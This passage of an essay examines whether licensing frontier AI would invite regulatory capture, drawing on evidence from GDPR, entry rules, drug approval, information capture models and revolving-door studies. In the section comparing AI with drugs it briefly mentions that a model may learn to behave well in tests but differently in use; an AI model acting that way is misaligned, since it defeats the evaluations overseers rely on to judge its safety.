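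Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, offer another explanation for the departure of apps from Google's store. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was removing apps that were outdated or broke its privacy rules. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed between the first and second quarters of that year, although GDPR applied equally to Apple's developers. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the revenue in Google's store.

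These objections seriously weaken the claim that GDPR drove out a third of apps. Janßen and colleagues compared developers inside and outside the EU. About 42 per cent of apps from EU developers left in the following year, against between 38 and 50 per cent in six other countries. They took this to mean that the law had affected developers everywhere, but Google's clean-up would produce the same pattern even if GDPR had done very little.

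The fall in new apps is better evidence, because entry also dropped by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't be the cause. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed. But entry began to fall before GDPR took effect. Developers could have been anticipating the law, or the market for apps could have been maturing. GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but nobody has found the comparison group needed to show that it halved their number.

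### Who gains from entry rules in 85 countries?

Each of these cases concerns a single industry or law. In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) compared the official steps for starting an ordinary company in 85 countries in 1999. They checked government publications with officials and local law firms, and counted only what the law required, leaving out bribes and unofficial delays.

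Starting a company took 2 procedures in Canada and 21 in the Dominican Republic, with an average of about 10. The minimum time ranged from 2 to 152 business days and averaged 47. Official costs averaged 47 per cent of a country's yearly income per person. In Italy, an entrepreneur needed 16 procedures, at least 62 business days and $3,946.

Djankov and colleagues found no evidence that countries with heavier entry rules had better products or less pollution, as would be expected if the rules screened out bad companies. They also found no evidence of more competition in these countries. Countries with heavier entry rules did have much more corruption and larger unofficial economies. Governments with more political rights and stronger limits on the executive had lighter rules, even after accounting for income.

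"The Regulation of Entry" (Djankov et al., 2002) concluded that the main beneficiaries of entry rules were officials. In this "tollbooth" theory, officials create requirements so that they can collect bribes, votes or campaign contributions from people who need to get past them. The industry need not gain. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a government with the power to block a model could use it to extract favours from the leading developers, a danger missing from the argument between Sacks and Amodei.

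Comparing countries can't establish that the rules caused the corruption, because governments that are already corrupt may write more rules. Djankov and colleagues also acknowledge that poor countries may have copied well-meant rules from rich ones. More importantly for AI, they deliberately studied a simple company exempt from industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones. Their results are therefore good evidence against making a shopkeeper visit 16 offices, but little evidence about testing a dangerous product.

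### An approval system that lets rivals in

Drug approval has also helped new competitors. A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent protection has ended. Since 1984, American generic manufacturers have been able to rely on the original drug's clinical trials if they show that their copy is equivalent. Patients cannot check equivalence themselves, so without official approval they might pay more for a familiar brand. Approval lets a pharmacist substitute a pill from a company the patient has never heard of.

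Entry rules still affect competition. *Peltzman Revisited* examines what happened after Congress renewed the user fee system for generic drugs in 2017 and regulatory barriers to manufacturing fell. Significantly more manufacturers entered, and consumers paid less for prescription drugs. The paper estimates that easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but that the gains from competition outweigh the loss.

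Critics of AI licensing can point out that competition increased in this case when barriers fell, while supporters can reply that this happened without abolishing approval. The finding again rests mainly on a comparison of before and after a reform, and the estimates of gains and losses come from an economic model. It also concerns copies, which regulators can compare with a product they already know. A company adapting an approved AI model might benefit from a similar shortcut, but a newcomer with an original frontier model would have no earlier tests to rely on.

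### How closely does frontier AI resemble these industries?

| Feature | Airlines before 1978 | Medicines | Web vendors and apps | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 16 airlines with confirmed routes in 1938 | Many firms, but often few drugs for one disease | Hundreds of vendors, millions of apps | A handful of leading developers |
| Setup cost apart from regulation | Moderate | High | Low for most apps | Billions of dollars |
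| Speed of product change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Foreign competition | None on domestic routes | Foreign firms need the same approval | Worldwide, though GDPR covers foreign firms serving the EU | Strong, and downloadable models are hard to exclude |
| Severity of harm | Crashes, under separate safety rules | Injury and death of patients | Mostly loss of privacy | Possibly mass casualties |

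The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep the airline industry closed because its permission was the main thing a new airline lacked. When Congress opened the routes, companies could get aircraft and start flying. A would-be frontier developer also needs billions of dollars for training, so a licence would probably deter fewer entrants than the Board did. Many apps, by contrast, cost so little to make that a few days of legal work could deter a developer, so the fall in new apps is a poor guide to what a frontier licence would do.

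However, each missing competitor would matter more in frontier AI. Google's store still had nearly two million apps at the end of 2018. If a licence kept out one of six frontier developers, customers would lose a sixth of their possible suppliers.

Fast product change could weaken the advantages that early entrants and companies with good records have in Carpenter's model. A regulator that expects better products soon has less reason to hurry the first one through, so arriving early is worth less. A company's record may also lose value quickly. Carpenter assumes that a company's effect on danger stays constant from one product to the next, but ten safe chatbots may be little evidence that the company's next AI model is safe if that model can run a laboratory. On the other hand, fast change could make delays more harmful, since a four-month delay that hardly matters to a drug that will sell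 for decades could make a frontier model obsolete before its release.

AI also differs from airlines in its exposure to foreign competition. No foreign airline could undercut United between Chicago and New York, so American passengers had to pay the Board's fares. GDPR applied to foreign companies if they served people in the EU. An AI law could likewise cover foreign developers who sell in the United States, though with much less effect on models that people download.

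Drug licensing is the closest match to frontier AI licensing, because the harm can be severe and the licence exists to prevent it. Under the Civil Aeronautics Board, airline customers lost competition without gaining safety, since another agency certified the aircraft. With drugs and frontier models, some loss of competition could be worth accepting for greater safety. But severe harm also gives even an honest regulator more reason to wait, and delay hurts newcomers most. Clinical trials measure harm in people who take the drug, but nobody can run a trial of an AI-enabled catastrophe, so tests of frontier models would have to rely on indirect signs. These tests would be very noisy, in Carpenter's terms, which would make the regulator depend more on what it already knows about the company.

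## Would a regulator depend on the developers' expertise?

A regulator that can't learn much from tests has to rely on other knowledge of a model. The developer's employees have most of that knowledge because they have seen the training data, the failed experiments and the unpublished test results. Information capture is influence that comes from controlling the facts and expertise a regulator relies on. A developer that conceals a danger gets a rule that is too weak, and one that conceals how well a cheap test works may get a rule requiring a more expensive test that its smaller rivals can't afford.

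### The price of an honest report

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published as an article in 1991, Laffont and Tirole worked out how private knowledge becomes influence. In their model, a monopoly produces something for the public, an agency oversees it, and Congress sets the terms. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress doesn't. The agency sometimes finds out, and it can then report the truth or say that it found nothing, but it can't invent evidence.

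Congress sees what the firm spends, but not whether a low cost comes from hard work or from good technology. It reimburses the firm's costs and adds a fee for the effort of cutting them. Suppose that an effort of *e* costs the firm ψ(e) = ½e², in millions of dollars. An inefficient firm needs an effort of 4 to reach the target cost, so Congress has to offer a fee of 8. An efficient firm starts two units closer to the target. It needs an effort of only 2, which costs it 2, and it keeps the other 6 as a rent. In general the rent is

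Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where *e* is the effort an inefficient firm would need and Δβ is the efficient firm's head start.

If the agency reports that the firm is efficient, Congress cuts the fee and the rent disappears. The firm would therefore give up to 6 for the agency's silence. It would probably offer favours, such as the prospect of a job, and these are a wasteful way to pay someone. Let it cost the firm 1 + λ to give the agency something worth 1. Congress can then keep the agency honest by paying it *s* for a report that the firm is efficient, instead of its ordinary income *s\**, as long as

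(1 + λ)(s − s\*) ≥ Φ(e)

If λ is 1, the bonus must be at least 3. Congress can also reduce what the firm gains from silence. If it asks for an effort of 3 instead of 4, the efficient firm's rent falls to 4 and the necessary bonus to 2. But a firm that really is inefficient then runs at a higher cost, and its customers pay more. Laffont and Tirole show that Congress should both pay for the report and reduce the gain from silence, which prevents bribes at the public's expense.

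In this model, a group's influence depends partly on whether it gains when the agency hides information from Congress. An uninformed Congress settles for lower output, which can benefit people who live near a polluting factory. It doesn't benefit customers who want more output at lower prices, so they have no reason to reward the agency for hiding information.

The model describes a monopoly's costs, not a licence, so it has to be adapted for AI. The hidden fact would be that a new AI model is dangerous, and the rent would be the profit from releasing it anyway. If that profit were $1 billion and λ were 1, the agency would need a reward of $500 million for reporting the danger, which no legislature would pay. Officials with a strong sense of public duty would need less, and Laffont and Tirole count such scruples as part of λ. Congress could also reduce the profit at stake by letting the agency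 restrict some uses of an AI model rather than ban it, or reduce the agency's discretion by making a certain test result block the release automatically. Either change would leave the agency with fewer favours it could sell to developers. But restricting only some uses would protect the public less, and an automatic block would stop officials from overruling a bad test.

Laffont and Tirole take as given how often the agency discovers the truth, but suggest thinking of it as a result of the agency's budget. For AI, this frequency could matter more than bribery. In the example with a rent of 4, an efficient firm keeps an expected rent of 2 if the agency discovers the truth half the time, but 3.6 if the agency discovers it one time in ten, without needing to influence anybody.

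### Influence without a bribe

*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models capture without a bribe. The regulator can pay for its own study of a firm, or pass on a less accurate study that the firm supplies free. The government rewards the regulator for delivering a study and can't tell which kind it has received. Using the firm's study saves the regulator money, and the firm gains from the government's poorer information, so neither has to promise the other anything.

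Licensing would change who gains from a poor test. Suppose the regulator's own test correctly classifies 90 per cent of both safe and dangerous models, and the developer's test 60 per cent. The developer's test would then pass four in ten dangerous models and fail four in ten safe ones, compared with one in ten of each for the regulator's test. A developer confident that its model is safe should therefore prefer the regulator's test. The regulator should worry more about a developer that doubts its model is safe, or one that offers a test nearly every model passes.

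Agrell and Gautier's examples come from industries other than AI. America's Occupational Safety and Health Administration has relied heavily on standards written by trade and professional associations. Between 1971 and 2004 its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 while the number of American workers doubled. When it regulated vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics, it accepted an estimate from industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In Sweden, the electricity regulator endorsed the industry association's scheme for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament later demanded independent rules, the regulator's proposal still drew on the scheme's structure and amounts. The vinyl chloride case is more telling because the industry estimate was later checked against the actual cost.

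An agency can also have too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, points out that American agencies must consider every comment on a proposed rule, while commenters have no obligation to be brief. An agency that overlooks a technical objection may lose in court. Companies therefore have good reason to send everything they have, and groups with less money eventually stop reading it. This can happen even if officials are determined to resist the industry and companies don't intend to overwhelm them.

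Much of the contact takes place before an agency publishes a proposal. Wagner cites a preliminary study of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before proposing a rule, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. One company spent nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, before the agency had properly started on its own. One official said that the agency and industry help each other.

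These counts show who talked to the agency, but not whether the rules got worse. Officials regulating a factory's valves have to talk to people who run factories. But if only one side can check the details, nobody else is likely to notice when a helpful suggestion also gives that side a concession.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty links this dependence to the complexity of the subject. In his model, from *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), an agency can learn about policy only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. The firm also invests less in regulating itself if it expects a hostile agency to use that work against it. The leading developers' safety frameworks are self-regulation of this kind. If any internal test could become a legal duty or a reason to refuse a licence,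 a developer might run fewer tests, and the agency would learn less. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the effect would be in AI.

Congress faced a similar choice after the financial crisis of 2007. As McCarty (2013) recounts in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, some people wanted to break up the big banks and others opposed intervention. The middle position, which seems to have won, was to leave the banks' structure alone and give regulators more capacity and power to monitor them. A frontier licence would also be a middle course, and would depend just as much on the regulator's capacity.

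### Is a frontier model enough like a drug?

Drug regulators also depend on evidence from the companies they regulate. They manage because several conditions let them check that evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether frontier AI meets those conditions.

A drug regulator can combine evidence from thousands of people because the molecule sold in pharmacies is the same one patients took in the trial. An AI model, however, can change after approval. A developer or customer can train it further or connect it to software that lets it do new things, and either change may alter the danger. The regulator then needs to know what the developer changed to decide whether the result is a new product and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

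A regulator can easily identify the leading AI developers, but many other businesses adapt and run their models. These businesses may make decisions that affect safety without having the developer's private information about how the model works. Asking them for test results might create a lot of paperwork but teach the regulator little.

Carpenter and Ezell think measuring risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage and what it does to a patient. Trials with enough patients let statisticians estimate how often it will happen. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Developers rely partly on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but testers look for dangers they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests banks ran before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.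 A model may also have learned during training to behave well in tests but differently in use.

Drug companies need patients and clinics to test a drug, and they have to register it with the regulator before they study it in people. An AI developer, however, can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside the company knowing, so it could run ten tests and report only the best five. Even drug regulators struggle to enforce testing once a product is on sale. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies on drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008.

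AI development is also easier to hide than drug development. A company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret, because insurers and pharmacies would have to know about it. Thieves could also copy an AI model that its developer had decided not to release, whereas an unsuccessful drug does little harm on a laboratory shelf. A regulator that acts only at release would therefore act too late. Very large training runs leave traces, since they need data centres and a lot of electricity, and a company that rents out computing power could notice one. Carpenter and Ezell think this might make new models detectable. Detection would be harder if the developer owned its data centres.

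Doctors, insurers and courts support drug regulation by controlling how people use medicines after approval. AI has few equivalents yet. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They note that American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and that a few large developers would be easier to supervise than many. Some of their facts have become outdated since 2024, because state laws now require developers to report serious incidents.

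A law could address several of these weaknesses by requiring developers to keep records of every test, report large training runs and disclose changes to a model. These requirements would not reveal how likely a catastrophe is, and developers may know little more about that than the regulator does. Their advantage is in knowing what they have tried and observed.

### Who has the expertise now?

The American government's main civilian evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July, Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the director was leaving after three months and that the institute's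 head would stand in for him. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the centre as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.

Britain created its institute before the United States did, and Japan and Canada followed. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That is small compared with the cost of training frontier models, but testing them costs far less. Even if an external evaluation cost ten times The Future Society's highest estimate, £100 million would pay for more than two dozen.

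An agency may find it harder to get skilled staff than money for tests, because it has to compete with the developers for many of the same specialists. But a few hundred people could watch five developers closely if they had the right skills and could see inside the companies. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but those examiners oversee far more firms.

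For now, access depends largely on the developer's consent. The 30 days of early access in the June executive order are voluntary, and no US statute yet requires developers to admit embedded evaluators like those in Amodei's November plan.

The depth of that access matters as much as its length. A tester who can only send prompts to a model sees only its answers, while an evaluator inside the company could also examine the model's parameters and ask why the company stopped a particular experiment. Carpenter and Ezell warn that tests of behaviour alone can mislead, and that developers' records of their internal tests may be incomplete or not exist. An evaluator who attends the company's meetings could learn things that no document request would uncover.

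Developers also have a large say in what counts as a test. They choose the methods in the safety frameworks that California makes them publish, though they do not choose the classified hacking tests in the June order. Private companies supply other tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of test questions that Scale released in October and that is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. A government can sensibly buy such a test if it employs chemists who can tell whether the test is good. Without them, it is like the government Agrell and Gautier describe, which pays for a study and cannot judge its quality.

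### What do companies tell AI regulators?

Researchers can observe part of this influence in public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They kept only cases in which the agency later published a response. After removing mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments, and used a language model to find the sources each one cited.

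The table gives the number of sources that each group cited compared with businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1\* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8\* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
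| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2\* |

\* Not reliably different from businesses.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any group except individuals, and they cited websites most often. About half of their comments cited their own work, a share similar to that of other organisations. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. About 42 per cent of citations to research were to preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

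Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over AI regulators through information. Their data support that conclusion, which counts against the simple view that companies overwhelm AI agencies with research papers. It is weaker evidence about the kind of knowledge that makes a regulator dependent. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results supplies valuable information without citing anyone. Tran and colleagues also left out attached reports, so a company could have sent 200 pages of technical material without affecting its count. Many businesses in the sample don't develop frontier models, and comments arrive after the private meetings that Wagner considers more influential.

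The trade associations' heavy use of legal sources fits Wagner's account fairly well. An agency that fears losing in court has to take a legal argument seriously, whoever makes it. The comments' effect on rules is unknown, because many of these requests have not led to regulation. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

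### Making the industry prove its case

Excluding the industry would also have drawbacks. One Environmental Protection Agency official told an interviewer that staff who worked only from textbooks would write "rules that are ridiculous" because they didn't understand what they were regulating. A developer's engineers may know that a proposed test gives a different result each time, or that a cheaper one detects the same danger. An agency that refuses to listen to them still depends on the developers, because it has to work from whatever they choose to publish. Distance from the industry also doesn't protect an agency from politicians, as the concern about CAISI's staff and the White House suggests.

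Rivalry between companies can make their information more trustworthy. Agrell and Gautier cite a model by David Austen-Smith and John Wright in which two competing groups lobby a politician who can check their claims at a cost. The lobbying leaves the politician better informed on average, and having a rival can discourage a group from distorting information. The leading AI developers compete fiercely and employ people who can spot a weakness in another company's test. Their rivalry should work well as a check where their interests differ, for instance over a test that suits only models kept on a company's own servers. It won't help where they all want the same thing, such as fewer inspections.

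A sceptical regulator can also obtain better evidence than it could produce itself. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) shows that an outside party can sometimes supply better information to an agency than to a political leader because of the agency's policy preferences. Carpenter and Ezell describe something similar in drug approval, where the company does more testing because the regulator demands more proof than the company would want. The company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its future profits depend on later approvals.

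How much a regulator depends on developers is partly determined by who bears the burden of proof. Approval regulation gives developers a strong incentive to produce convincing evidence, whereas if an agency can only block releases, developers do best by disclosing as little as the law allows. Anthropic's June framework and the Senate draft rely on a power to block, which makes them more vulnerable to information capture unless they also give the government strong rights to access companies' internal information. But approval regulation also favours companies with a track record, as in Carpenter's model, so it makes officials less dependent on developers while giving established developers more protection.

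Governments can pool expertise as well as demand it from developers. The Food and Drug Administration had help developing modern clinical trials, and took much of its approach to staged testing from cancer researchers outside the agency. Public evaluators in several countries could likewise share test methods and check each other's results. Carpenter and Ezell caution that if every country adopts the same methods, nobody finds out whether different ones would have worked better. An agency can also hire people who have built frontier models. This is probably the quickest way to gain the knowledge it lacks, though some of them may want to return to the industry.

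## What would the revolving door do to an AI licensing agency?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. The usual fear is that officials will go easy on companies they hope to work for, but the same hope could make them stricter. Officials who come from the industry may also favour it without wanting anything in return.

### How a future job can change an official's decisions

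Suppose an official is reviewing a developer's safety tests and would like to work there in two years. The best way to get hired depends on why the developer recruits from the agency. If it wants someone who can influence the agency's decisions through friends there, the official has reason to avoid making enemies at the company. If it wants someone who understands the tests, the official has reason to master them and can demonstrate that knowledge by writing a tough, well-argued review.

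A favour of this kind doesn't require an agreement. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit deal, which a whistleblower can expose. With the revolving door, officials and firms can learn what to expect by looking at what happened to earlier officials.

Ambitious officials might also favour complicated rules, because companies pay more for people who understand such rules. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) call this "regulatory schooling" in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. An official who helped write a 400-page licensing manual would be valuable to any developer that had to follow it. The manual would also cost a newcomer more to learn, so officials could create an entry barrier that no developer had asked for. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would not be capture, because the industry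 did not cause it, but it would hurt newcomers just as much.

### Patents for future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and their supervisors have little time to check the decisions. Many examiners leave within a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. They describe an examiner's decision as

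y = θx + η + ε

Here *y* is how generously the examiner treats a firm, *x* is how much the examiner wants to work there, and η and ε are what the examiner thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. But η may be related to *x*. An examiner who admires a firm's work might approve more of its applications and also want a job there, without favouring it.

The table shows how much more often examiners who later joined law firms approved applications from particular firms. The average approval rate was 63 per cent.

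| Firm that filed the application | Extra approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The firm that later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 |
| Other firms in the same postal district | 4.2 to 7.5 |
| Other firms elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 |

The ranges reflect different statistical controls. The lowest figure for future employers, 8.5 points, comes from comparing each examiner's decisions about their future employer with their decisions about other firms, adjusting for each firm's usual success rate. Examiners could not pick easy applications from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit.

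The leniency towards nearby firms suggests that examiners were favouring firms they might later work for, since someone who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other firms there. The extra approvals for future employers also rose from 7.4 points in years of weak job growth to 16 in years of strong growth, although an examiner's honest opinion of a firm shouldn't depend on the job market. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed did not.

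The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. Yet these examiners' other patents received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' did. The prospect of a law firm job may have attracted better examiners, or made them work harder, while biasing their decisions about the firms they hoped to join. These findings are strong evidence of favouritism, though Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they don't show explicit deals. An examiner might simply avoid annoying a firm that could soon offer them a job.

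### Paying for connections

Companies also hire former officials to influence people who are still in government. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist still knew as much about policy and procedure but had lost a powerful contact. The lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent on average. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior.

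The paper also reports a sharp fall in revenue after a small number of unexpected departures, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). These cases help address the possibility that a senator's departure might coincide with a change in what clients want, such as after an election that changes the party in power. An earlier column by the same economists, *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists* (2010), put the loss of revenue at 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year.

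Clients were clearly paying for access as well as knowledge, but the study doesn't show that this changed the laws. That one connection also explains only about a quarter of the revenue. If an AI agency had a few powerful officials, their former colleagues could probably earn a good deal by knowing them, even if developers gained little from the access.

### Lawyers and bank regulators who were tougher

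In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of these lawyers also left for private law firms. The researchers measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

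SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher than others while at the agency. Compared with joining a firm in the middle of the sample for experience of such cases, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms may have wanted good prosecutors. The results could also mean that able lawyers both win cases and get better jobs, although the results held after deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving.

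However, lawyers who joined these specialist firms were more lenient on some measures if they were based in Washington or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. Connections may matter more in these cases.

The study covers only cases in which the SEC has filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found former staff contacting current staff long before cases reached litigation. An AI developer could likewise gain most from an early conversation with agency staff about which tests it needs to run.

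Lucca and colleagues studied about 35,000 career histories that current and former bank regulators had posted on a professional networking site. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, and agencies also hired more people at those times. If officials earned bank jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left then. Lucca and colleagues therefore consider the pattern evidence against an exchange of favours and for regulatory schooling.

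But banks facing enforcement orders need people who understand regulators, so they might hire more former officials regardless of how those officials had behaved in office. The career histories also don't show how each official treated a particular bank. Lucca and colleagues call the test "naïve to some extent" and say it can't rule out favouritism in individual decisions. The test is evidence against the idea that leniency dominates banking regulation, but it is weak evidence about any one official.

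Cox and Thomas (2019) conclude in *Revolving Elites* that research has not settled whether departing staff weakened the SEC. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) finds that researchers' views of the revolving door vary with the agency they study. It therefore matters which agency's officials an AI licensing official would most resemble.

The closest match to an AI licensing official is probably a patent examiner. Both decide whether to grant something valuable to an applicant that might later employ them, or whose lawyers might. SEC lawyers are a weaker match because they can impress future employers by beating them in open court, while much of an AI safety review would be confidential. However, a bad patent rarely makes the news, while an official who approved a model that caused a disaster could lose their reputation and career. A team would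 also probably decide on a frontier licence, whereas a patent examiner works largely alone. These differences from patent examination should make favouritism harder, though they wouldn't remove the motive.

### Sharing the industry's view

Officials can also favour an industry because they have come to share the outlook of the people in it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes how people give more weight to the opinions of those they identify with, consider high in status or know socially. In one experiment he cites, people offered more money to "stars" who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz, although the quiz had nothing to do with the money.

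The revolving door encourages regulators to identify with the companies they oversee. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. When a lobbyist is a former colleague, and the official may soon take the same job, the official can easily feel that they are on the same side. When staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company in 2010, an executive mistook one of the company's regular government supervisors for one of the visitors. The supervisor replied, "No, I'm one of you."

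Before the financial crisis, the SEC let the big investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital, which allowed them to borrow more. It received new oversight powers in exchange but hardly used them. The officials may have sincerely believed that the banks understood their own risks better than anyone else. An AI agency could make a similar mistake by relying too heavily on a developer's own tests.

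Cultural capture might not always weaken rules. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they care about the environment. An AI agency might also attract people worried about catastrophic risk. If many of them had worked on safety at the same leading developer, they might see its methods as the right way to test a model. They could then require every company to use those methods, which would be expensive for rivals that test differently. Officials from venture capital might just as sincerely see slow releases as the main danger.

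This explanation is plausible but very hard to test. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak "completely" concedes the problem of proving it, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes. In one relevant test, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers hired from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. That test used only 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, and working for a law firm may shape people differently from working for an AI developer.

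Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* in early 2024. In seven of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned that technical or social status influences policymakers. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way Kwak thinks bank regulators identified with banks. But few governments were regulating frontier models at the time, so officials had less opportunity to form such ties.

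### Who has moved between AI companies and government?

Recent career moves show that people making American and British AI policy are exposed to these pressures, but they aren't evidence that anyone did a favour.

Collin Burns, who had worked at the leading AI developer Anthropic, became head of the American government's AI evaluation centre in April 2026 and left within a week. Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) said that officials pushed him out because of his time at Anthropic, with which the Trump administration was in a dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

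Rejecting Burns may have protected the centre from one developer's influence, or from the appearance of it. The centre also lost someone who knew how such a developer works. An administration would make the licensing agency less independent if it excluded former employees of a company it dislikes but accepted those of the company's rivals.

People from venture capital have also held influential AI posts at the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposes an approval process for AI, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, as Constantin reported. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) shortly before becoming a White House AI adviser in 2025.

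Venture capital firms can own shares in dozens of young AI companies, and a strict licence could reduce the value of those shares. An official who hopes to work in venture capital therefore has a reason to favour weak rules, while one who hopes to work at a leading developer might have a reason to favour rules its rivals can't meet. But Sacks may oppose licensing because he sincerely thinks markets and courts work better, so we can't tell from his career why he holds that view.

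Officials and advisers move to AI companies as well. In October 2025, Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had set up Britain's AI Security Institute, took advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft. In August 2026, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had co-led the expert group whose 2025 report informed SB 53. He advised on the law but did not enforce it, and there is no sign that he had a job at Anthropic in mind at the time.

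An earlier European case is more clearly linked to the content of a rule. Experts told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding the French AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. He tried to weaken the rule after he left government, so the case is not evidence of how he behaved in office.

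People who never work at an agency can also influence it. The staff of the American evaluation centre report only informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If an adviser in that office came from a developer or an investment firm, checking the careers of the centre's staff would not reveal the connection.

### Five employers and a lot of equity

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered, and some did not consider it a major issue. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to join it after a government job. Another expected that once regulation began, staff would move between government and industry almost as much as they do in defence, because an agency's reading of a single line of law could decide whether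 a company survived.

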